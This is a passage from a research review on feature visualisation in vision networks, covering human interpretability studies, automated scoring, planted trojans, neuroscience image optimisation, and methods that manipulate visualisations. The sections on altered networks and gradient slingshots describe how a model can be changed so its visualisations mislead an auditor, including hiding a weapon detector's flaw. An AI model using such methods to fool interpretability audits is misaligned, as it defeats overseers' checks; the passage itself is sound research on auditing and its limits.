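The arrangement with 18 references was the same as in the first experiment, but optimised images scored ten points lower, so the exact scores depend on the channels and the participants. The photographs' lead was more consistent and appeared in all four arrangements the researchers tried. The ten participants with experience of such networks did no better than the other 13. In the first experiment, channels picked by hand for their clear images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

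Borowski and colleagues tested people on photographs because researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural pictures, though this may seem unfair when some participants had already been shown photographs. The optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the team stopped the optimisation at the photographs' activation level, the images lost contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so weaker optimised images would probably not have helped.

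### Whether optimised images isolate causes

Optimised images might still be better for showing which part of a picture causes the response, even if photographs are better for helping people recognise similar photographs. A photograph contains things that tend to occur together, such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face, whereas gradient ascent changes only what affects the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel. A program covered part of the photograph with a plain square 90 pixels wide, tried every position, and kept two copies, the one that activated the channel least and the one that activated it most. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's eyes,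 for example, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are visible.

The test covered 18 channels, two from each of the nine modules, and five groups of 50 people recruited online. Guessing would again give 50%:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% |

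People without references did significantly worse than every other group, but the other groups did not differ significantly from each other. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules did nearly as well as people with references. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose hidden area varied less in colour.

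These results do not support the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes. However, while photographs led by 84% to 65% when the same team repeated the first task online with 260 people, that lead disappeared in the task with covered photographs. Perhaps the optimised images contain some information about causes that makes up for their unfamiliar look.

The task was also poorly suited to showing a difference. No reference images raised accuracy by more than about eight points, not even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to an important patch. The square covers 16% of the picture, enough to hide an eye and much of the face, so the task could not test the fine distinctions where optimised images should help most.

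The method may also matter. In a similar experiment by Fel and colleagues with output neurons, MACO images did better than images from the 2017 recipe.

### Larger and newer networks

Researchers developed the 2017 recipe largely on GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs, this time to compare nine networks. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as the smallest, GoogLeNet. Some had the same architecture but different training, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned pictures.

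For each network, they picked 84 units at random and collected 30 answers per unit from at least 63 people. They gathered more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

Optimised images were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks for which the researchers made them. Poor settings may explain this, since the recipe's settings suit GoogLeNet best. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran the ascent on each unit until it stopped making progress. They also searched for the largest weight on the diversity term that still gave images that activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. They left the rest of the recipe unchanged, so the newer networks may still be at some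 disadvantage.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did significantly better with optimised images than the ordinary one. This supports what Engstrom and colleagues had concluded by eye, that adversarial training makes the images clearer. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful.

Zimmermann and colleagues left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. The method used by Ghiasi and colleagues adds strong noise to the image during optimisation, which Zimmermann and colleagues regard as effectively a random search. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unreadable, so the structure in those transformer images may depend heavily on the noise.

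A further test on the two versions of ResNet-50 made the question harder by using less extreme photographs. The two photographs had previously come from the extreme ends of a unit's range, but now the stronger one was at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with optimised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, so the optimised images seem to have helped only with the rarest and strongest responses.

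People also had trouble telling when optimised images had misled them. Confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost every network when the references were photographs, but this was true for at most two networks when the references were optimised images.

### A program in place of the viewers

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two pictures look. DreamSim's developers adjusted it to match human judgements.

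Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two photographs to choose between. With s for the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α × [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 trials. The paper sets α to 0.16, but the formula then could not give a score above 0.65, because the similarities lie between −1 and 1. The reported scores reach 0.99, so the program presumably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying.

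Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is then 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and p is 92%.

The scores agreed closely with the human data from 2023, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human answers would limit any method to about 0.82 on single units. They then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and checked the choices with 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

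DreamSim compares only how the pictures look and has no other information about the unit. If that is enough to reproduce human scores, people may also succeed largely by matching appearances, without working out what the unit detects. Photographs would then have an advantage as references because they look more like the photographs in the question. However, the main comparison used only photographs as references, so it doesn't directly test this explanation of their lead.

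With the automated score, the researchers could examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. When a ResNet-50 was trained, its average score rose sharply to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. A high score can therefore mean that a unit detects something very simple.

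An exploratory comparison with two kinds of sparse autoencoder found no systematic advantage for sparse features over the original units. In the ratings of vision transformers, by contrast, people found the sparse features more interpretable in every layer. The two studies used different networks, and the first measured how well a program could match pictures, while the second measured how people judged them.

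### Answers by elimination

Participants can also answer correctly without understanding the unit, by using the weakly activating references. If these all show ears of corn and one of the two photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the right answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked in the middle, 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs reveal almost nothing about a unit, so people should have scored 50%:

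| Network | Informative references (2023) | Uninformative references (2026) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

The ranking of the two networks reverses when their scores are compared with these baselines. The true baseline for the earlier studies may also be higher than 50%, which would make the 65% for optimised images in the online replication less impressive. However, Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, and participants may find it harder to eliminate an answer using optimised images of what a unit responds to least.

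Elimination cannot fully explain why photographs did better than feature visualisations. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, photographs also did better when each trial showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that didn't involve choosing between photographs. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The study covered sparse features from the last layers of six vision transformers, and 377 people passed its checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for a ViT-B trained with class labels, about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2. But people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features.

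Participants saw a MACO image of each feature together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded in them. The study therefore shows how well people understood the features from all this evidence combined, but not whether the MACO image helped.

### Finding planted flaws

A researcher may also want to discover unknown faults. Photographs can reveal a fault only if the collection happens to contain something that triggers it. Optimised images do not have this restriction, because gradient ascent can produce things that no photograph in the collection shows.

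Casper and colleagues tested this use in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They trained 12 hidden faults, called trojans, into an ImageNet classifier. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong label when its trigger appears. Some triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph, others were styles such as wood grain, and others ordinary objects such as a fork. Because the researchers had planted the triggers, they knew the right answers, which are rarely known for units that arise in normal training.

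People looked at synthesised images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the most successful method, they chose correctly 49% of the time. This method searches an image generator for features that push the classifier towards the wrong label, so it combines a class objective with a strong image prior.

The study also applied ordinary feature visualisation to the output neuron for the wrong label and to a set of inner neurons strongly connected with it. The images for the inner neurons were less useful. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so the image for any single neuron may not show it. Images for several inner neurons also contain many features unrelated to the trigger.

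This counts against using inner-layer images to find faults in a particular class, but it is much weaker evidence that the images describe the inner neurons incorrectly. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise forks might respond to thin parallel lines, and an accurate image of those lines could still lead a viewer to choose the wrong option.

### Optimising images for living neurons

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of ascent to look for the preferred stimuli of real neurons. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate the gradient of a real neuron's response. A fitted network takes its place in a loop with four steps:

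1. Show an animal many pictures and record how its neurons respond.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response from the picture.
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and use gradient ascent to find a picture with a high predicted response for one neuron.
4. Show that picture to the animal and record the real neuron.

The last step is essential because gradient ascent also selects images whose responses the network overestimates. Suppose picture A would produce a response of 5, and the network predicts this correctly. Picture B would produce a response of only 3, but the network predicts 7. Gradient ascent would select B, and only a recording can show that A produces the stronger response. An artificial unit does not have this problem, since a program can measure its activation exactly.

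In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. They then used the network to create pictures optimised to excite the neurons and showed these pictures to the same neurons, a procedure they called an inception loop. The neurons responded significantly more strongly to the optimised pictures than to control pictures.

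The results also changed the account of what these neurons prefer. In the standard model, cells in this area prefer Gabor patches, which are small sets of blurred parallel stripes. But many of the optimised pictures contained more complex features, which also occur in natural scenes. The real neurons responded strongly to these pictures, so the complexity cannot be merely an artefact of the fitted network.

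In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) studied macaque monkeys, targeting V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They took a network that already recognised objects and fitted a connection from one of its inner layers to the recorded sites, rather than training a whole network on the recordings. Their optimised pictures drove 68% of the sites beyond their activity for natural pictures, compared with 1% expected by chance. On average, responses were about 40% higher than those to natural pictures.

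They also tried to activate one site while keeping others quiet, and had considerable success even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. This is a stricter test than raising one site's response, because a high-contrast picture might excite many neurons at once.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving images for visual neurons*, used recordings from macaques instead of a fitted network to guide the search. An image generator produced pictures from codes, a monkey viewed them, and a genetic algorithm combined and altered the codes of the pictures that excited the neuron most. The evolved pictures activated neurons more than large numbers of natural pictures did. A new picture's similarity to the evolved ones also helped predict how strongly a neuron would respond to it. The search is still limited to pictures the generator can produce.

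These experiments show that synthesised pictures can make real neurons respond very strongly. Most do not test whether a person could look at such a picture and predict the neuron's response to an ordinary scene. The experiment that predicted responses from similarity comes closest, but a computer made the comparison.

### Brain responses that only a model has predicted

Two papers from 2026 optimise or generate pictures for regions of the human brain without the fourth step of the loop. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied TRIBE v2, a network that predicts fMRI signals, a measure of brain activity based on blood oxygen. The network takes features from V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video, and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

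For a region R of the brain, they maximised

J = (mean predicted response in R) − (mean predicted response elsewhere) − 0.001 × ‖S‖²

where S contains the strengths of the waves that make up the picture. Without the second term, the pictures tended to activate many regions at once. Bladon and Bent deliberately used no image generator, because a generator could supply a face even if the brain model did not ask for one.

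Bladon and Bent optimised five still pictures for each of seven brain regions. From the first visual area to V4, the patterns grew larger and more organised. The pictures for an area that responds to motion contained streaks. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for a region that responds to scenes contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as buildings or landscapes.

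They also compared predicted responses in the face area:

| Picture | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised picture | 0.339 |

The optimised picture has about four times the predicted response of the photograph. But the comparison uses only one photograph, so another face might have scored much higher. The model that guided the ascent also scored its result, so errors like the one for picture B can go unnoticed. A colour version reached 0.343 partly through fine textures that Bladon and Bent regard as adversarial.

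The pictures are better evidence about TRIBE v2 than about the brain, and the paper mainly uses them that way. The model has learned some of the preferences that neuroscientists had already measured. However, the displayed set for the face area replaces one of the five regular results with the clearest face the method had produced, though Bladon and Bent report that all five runs produced facial features.

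Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, present a method called Vis-Lens that avoids a separate ascent for every picture. They used fMRI recordings from people who had viewed photographs, and trained a small network to compress CLIP's description of each photograph into a code. The training pulls codes towards one centre if the chosen brain region responded above average and towards another if it responded below average. The allowed spread around the centre is roughly

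spread = λ / |r|

where r is the region's response in standard deviations. With λ = 1, a photograph with a response of 2 has a spread of 0.5, while one with a response of 0.1 has a spread of 10. Strong responses therefore gather near the centres, and weak ones can lie almost anywhere.

To make a new picture, the program moves the code z of an existing one towards a centre μ,

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

and turns the result back into a CLIP description, from which a diffusion model generates the picture. Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, an earlier method that moves the CLIP description along one straight line for an increase and the opposite way for a decrease. These are the predicted changes for three regions:

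| Region | Increase: Vis-Lens, BrainACTIV | Decrease: Vis-Lens, BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | 0.89, 0.98 | −0.58, −0.48 |
| Occipital place area | 0.70, 0.70 | −0.82, −0.17 |
| TE2p | 0.24, 0.21 | −0.14, +0.15 |

Vis-Lens lowered the predicted response more than BrainACTIV in all seven regions compared. It raised the predicted response more in three regions, equally in one and less in three. Its main advantage is therefore finding pictures that a region responds to weakly, which ordinary activation maximisation does not search for.

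The scoring is more independent than in the TRIBE v2 study because Vis-Lens generates its pictures through CLIP but predicts the brain's response with a different network, based on DINO. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a model fitted to another person, and the predicted changes mostly stayed similar. In a region that responds to written words, though, the predicted decrease shrank from 0.28 to 0.09.

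A second model can catch errors that only the first makes, but both may be wrong about generated pictures that differ from the photographs used in the recordings. In the macaque experiment, about a third of the sites did not exceed their natural range, even with pictures optimised to make them do so. Zhao and colleagues leave the corresponding test of Vis-Lens on people to future work.

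## Whether the images reflect how the network handles ordinary pictures

Optimised images often activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, and they look unlike anything in the network's training data. The computation that makes a unit respond to such an image might therefore play no part when the network processes a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test pictures.

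### Altered networks

Geirhos and colleagues first built networks with misleading visualisations. They added a small circuit to the last layer of GoogLeNet, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. An altered unit still responds to photographs as it did before, for instance to those of feathers, but at every stage of a feature visualisation it behaves like a different unit, such as one for doughnuts. Gradient ascent therefore produces an image of doughnuts, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. The team shuffled the visualisations of the whole layer in this way, and made those of some units show the Mona Lisa.

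The trick works because the two kinds of picture are easy to tell apart. The added classifier, which has only a few layers, correctly classified 99.49% of the pictures in a held-out test. It was just as accurate when the team switched off the random shifts, scalings and rotations, although doing so changed the visualisations substantially.

A second alteration needs no classifier and relies on the difference in activation strength. It adds units that stay silent on photographs but dominate the response to the much stronger patterns that gradient ascent creates. In ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one inner layer nearly the same visualisation. The networks' behaviour on photographs hardly changed:

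| Network and alteration | ImageNet accuracy before | After | Same prediction on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, added classifier | 69.1% | 68.7% | 98.6% |
| ResNet-50, silent units | – | no change | 100% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, silent units | 63.9% | 63.8% | – |

The last column covers 5,878 photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's categories.

### Manipulation by retraining

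Both alterations add parts to the network, so someone who inspects the architecture could discover them. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) instead retrained the existing weights. Their method changes how a unit responds to the unnatural images that a search passes through, so that gradient ascent leads towards a picture chosen in advance. It also keeps the layer's activations on photographs close to their old values.

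They tried this on ResNet-50's output neuron for wolf spiders, with a photograph of a Dalmatian and a tennis ball as the target. The new visualisation had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the neuron still picked out wolf spiders almost perfectly. The method worked better on larger networks. In a series of classifiers for small pictures, accuracy fell by about 51 points in the smallest network and 2 in the largest. The largest network's visualisation was also closer to the target.

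Bareeva and colleagues also simulated an audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, deliberately labelling every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, the visualisation of CLIP's direction for assault rifles showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw, but afterwards it showed a penguin. The direction still separated rifles from other pictures perfectly, and the detector still recognised 98% of other weapons, compared with 99% before.

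To detect such manipulation, they suggest looking at the photographs that activate the unit most. The method preserves responses to photographs, so these should contradict the false visualisation. They compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.84 for the rifle direction, so about 91 photographs stayed the same, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. For the spider neuron it was 0.56, or about 72 photographs. The photograph that activated this neuron most now showed a Dalmatian, but none of the other 99 did.

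This check depends on having suitable labelled photographs, and Bareeva and colleagues expect it to work less well on unusual pictures. Someone could also change which photographs activate a unit most without changing its visualisation, as Nanfack and colleagues have done. Geirhos and colleagues cite that work and warn that even visualisations and photographs together may mislead. They expect attackers to revise their methods whenever auditors learn to detect the current ones, as has happened with adversarial examples.

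### Comparing optimised images and photographs layer by layer

Most networks contain no such tricks, so it matters more in practice whether an unaltered network processes optimised images and photographs in similar ways. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet's output neurons, because each has a known class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

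Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. For n neurons without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a neuron's ranks in the two lists. Suppose a layer has four neurons:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
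| Second cat photograph | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Visualisation for "cat" | 20 | 90 | 5 | 60 |

The neurons have the same order in both photographs, so the rank correlation between the photographs is 1. In the visualisation, the neurons rank third, first, fourth and second. The squared differences from their ranks in the photographs add up to 10, which gives a correlation of 0. The visualisation's larger activations don't affect this result because only the order counts.

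The team then placed each layer's result on a scale between two baselines:

score = (v − u) / (c − u)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, c the average between two photographs of the same class, and u the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

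The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes these visualisations along largely different paths from those it uses for photographs, and that the visualisations therefore do not explain how it handles natural images.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed merely because they were unlike the training data. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which had no categories in common with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class from these collections much more similarly than it processed a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph. An ordinary change of subject is therefore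 not enough to explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that the visualisations may be further from ImageNet than either collection is, but that would explain the different processing without making it less of a problem.

The low scores in the early layers are less worrying than they seem. Two photographs of cats rarely have the same edges in the same places, so the two baselines can be close. If c is 0.30 and u is 0.20, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.21 scores only 0.1, although it is just 0.09 below the upper baseline. The team left out a few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01. The low scores in the middle layers matter more, because those layers are supposed to detect textures and parts of objects that cats share.

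The comparison also seems to treat each position in the picture separately. A visualisation filled with cats' ears activates the channel for ears in many places where a photograph shows only background, which lowers the correlation even if both images activate the same channels. Comparing each channel's average activation across positions would separate differences in layout from differences in features.

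The evidence for visualisations of inner layers is indirect, because the test covered only output neurons. An image for a channel in layer 4a depends on far fewer layers. A similar test for that channel would have to use photographs that strongly activate it instead of photographs of a class. The result for output neurons is a reason to run that test, but does not predict its outcome.

A misleading visualisation could still pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass without showing that the unit does not respond to the cow.

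### What can be inferred from a maximum

The third argument is mathematical. A unit is a function f that assigns each picture an activation between 0 and 1. Even a perfect visualisation gives a viewer only the pictures with the lowest and highest activations, and those two values. The viewer has to use these to predict f(x) for a new picture x.

Someone who ignores the pictures can always guess the value halfway between the two activations. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

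|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For every unit and every method of prediction, there is another possible unit with the same four facts for which the prediction is wrong by at least that much on some picture. This holds for neural networks in general, for functions that only ever rise, and for functions made of straight pieces.

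A picture with a single pixel is enough to see why. Let x run from 0 for black to 1 for white. One unit's activation stays low until mid-grey and then climbs. Another's climbs at once and then levels off:

late(x) = 0.02x up to x = 0.5, and 0.01 + 1.98(x − 0.5) above it

early(x) = 1 − late(1 − x)

| Pixel | Late unit | Early unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
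| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 (white) | 1 | 1 |

Both units respond least to black and most to white, and gradient ascent ends at white for both. Yet mid-grey barely activates the late unit and almost fully activates the early unit. A viewer who predicts 0.5 for mid-grey is wrong by 0.49 for both units, and any other prediction has a larger error for one of them. The two units in the published proof have flat stretches instead of gentle slopes, so the error is exactly half the activation range.

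The visualisation would be enough to determine the function if the viewer knew that its slope never exceeds 1, because only the straight line f(x) = x can then rise from 0 to 1 between black and white. Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only under similarly strict conditions. Adversarial training brings networks closer to these conditions by making them less sensitive to small changes, but the team could still manipulate the visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

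Simple weighted sums can be ambiguous too. With two pixels, (3x₁ + x₂)/4 and (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 both have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white. If only the first pixel is white, the first sum gives 0.75 and the second 0.25.

Regularisation can remove this ambiguity. If the squares of the pixel values may add up to at most 1, the best picture is (0.95, 0.32) for the first sum and (0.32, 0.95) for the second, so each picture shows the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make visualisations reliable for functions of this kind, but they do not extend this to deep networks, where the best weights to show would depend on the picture.

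The theorems show only that successful prediction is not guaranteed, so they are consistent with the studies in which viewers predicted responses better than chance. Viewers may still succeed with the units that training happens to produce, but they cannot know in advance whether the obvious reading of a given unit is correct. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units for which the obvious reading is correct.

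They tested one consequence of the theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units with existing human scores, they ran gradient ascent from the photographs that activated each unit most and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would stay the same. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. But the relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a different measure of straightness showed no relationship (0.02). They describe the evidence as very preliminary.

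### Replies to the criticism

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may seldom be plausible, and say they built the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. Their example of a possible attacker is a start-up that wants to hide its model's behaviour from a regulator. Visualisations alone would be poor evidence in such an audit, because the company may control the network while the auditor's method is fixed and known. A researcher who trained the network has much less reason to worry about tampering. But the layer-by-layer comparison used an unaltered network, and the theorems apply whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

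Another reply is that better constraints could produce images that the network processes more like photographs. Some evidence supports this, but it is mostly indirect. Fel and colleagues designed MACO to keep images closer to natural ones by fixing the strength of each wave. However, Bareeva and colleagues' method also manipulated MACO images in preliminary tests, so this constraint does not protect against deliberate deception.

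VITAL, from 2025, addresses the problem more directly because it matches the activations of real photographs in several layers. This also makes it harder to judge by testing whether activations are similar, since it would score well partly because it optimises for that similarity. Görgün and colleagues found that in ResNet50, matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough for high-quality images. The test would be fairer on the blocks in between, because VITAL would not have adjusted the image to match them.

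*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides evidence about the cost of high activation. In a two-dimensional example with a known distribution, it compared two ways of reaching the same mean activation. One keeps only points above a threshold, much like choosing the most activating photographs. The other makes points gradually more likely as their activation rises, which is the principle behind EnergyDPS. The table gives the total variation distance from the original distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap:

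| Mean activation | Threshold | Gradual weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Gradual weighting stays closer to the original at every level, but both methods move away from it as the activation rises. A better constraint can therefore reduce the departure from natural pictures without removing it. The example involves no neural network, so it doesn't show whether pictures that look more natural also follow more natural paths through one.

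Changing the network may also help. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation in an altered version of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the ordinary version. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image. Still, their classifier, trained on images from GoogLeNet, distinguished the altered network's visualisations from photographs 99.19% of the time.

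The best-supported reply is that the images only need to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Researchers tested GoogLeNet's curve detectors with drawn curves and a handmade circuit, and *SALVE* (2025) tested a visualised feature by weakening its connections. In both cases, the evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from the follow-up tests, and it would hold even if gradient ascent had taken an unnatural path to the image.

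Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise researchers to combine them with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. *Feature Visualization* cautioned in 2017 that such images would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on their own. The criticism therefore applies mostly to work that treats an image as the final evidence of what a unit detects.

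### Settings chosen by eye

Researchers also influence the images through their choice of settings. According to an essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems, the program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, while the researcher adjusts the objective, regularisers and other settings until the images look intelligible. The essay describes the procedures as "implicitly optimized for human intelligibility".

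Even Geirhos and colleagues, who are critics of feature visualisation, chose the number of steps for their Mona Lisa figure by what "visually looked best", and they remark that there is no principled way to decide. Three of the six images took 512 steps, and the others took 6, 32 and 6. For the three with fewer steps, running more gave similar but oversaturated images, so the choice probably made little difference to what they showed. For an inner unit whose role is unknown, a similar choice could determine whether viewers see an animal or a texture.

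The effect can be large if researchers try many settings. Suppose a unit responds only to a texture, but each setting has a 10% chance of producing something that looks like an animal. With 20 independent settings, the chance of getting at least one such image is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who keeps the most recognisable image would usually report an animal. Real settings are not independent, so the figure only illustrates the direction of the bias.

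Explainable Intelligent Systems compares choosing a visualisation procedure for its clear images to a psychologist trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Trying several procedures is acceptable in exploratory work, but researchers testing whether units respond to intelligible features must fix the procedure in advance. Otherwise, clear images cannot show that the network's features are intelligible, because the researchers chose the procedure to produce such images.

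How much the settings matter seems to depend on the target. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) varied the regularisation for class images from ResNet50, VGG16 and InceptionV3. The images were broadly stable and easy to recognise as the intended class, which suggests that clear class images don't depend on one lucky choice of settings. But researchers can spot a bad setting for a class image because they know what the image should show, and they don't know this for an inner channel.
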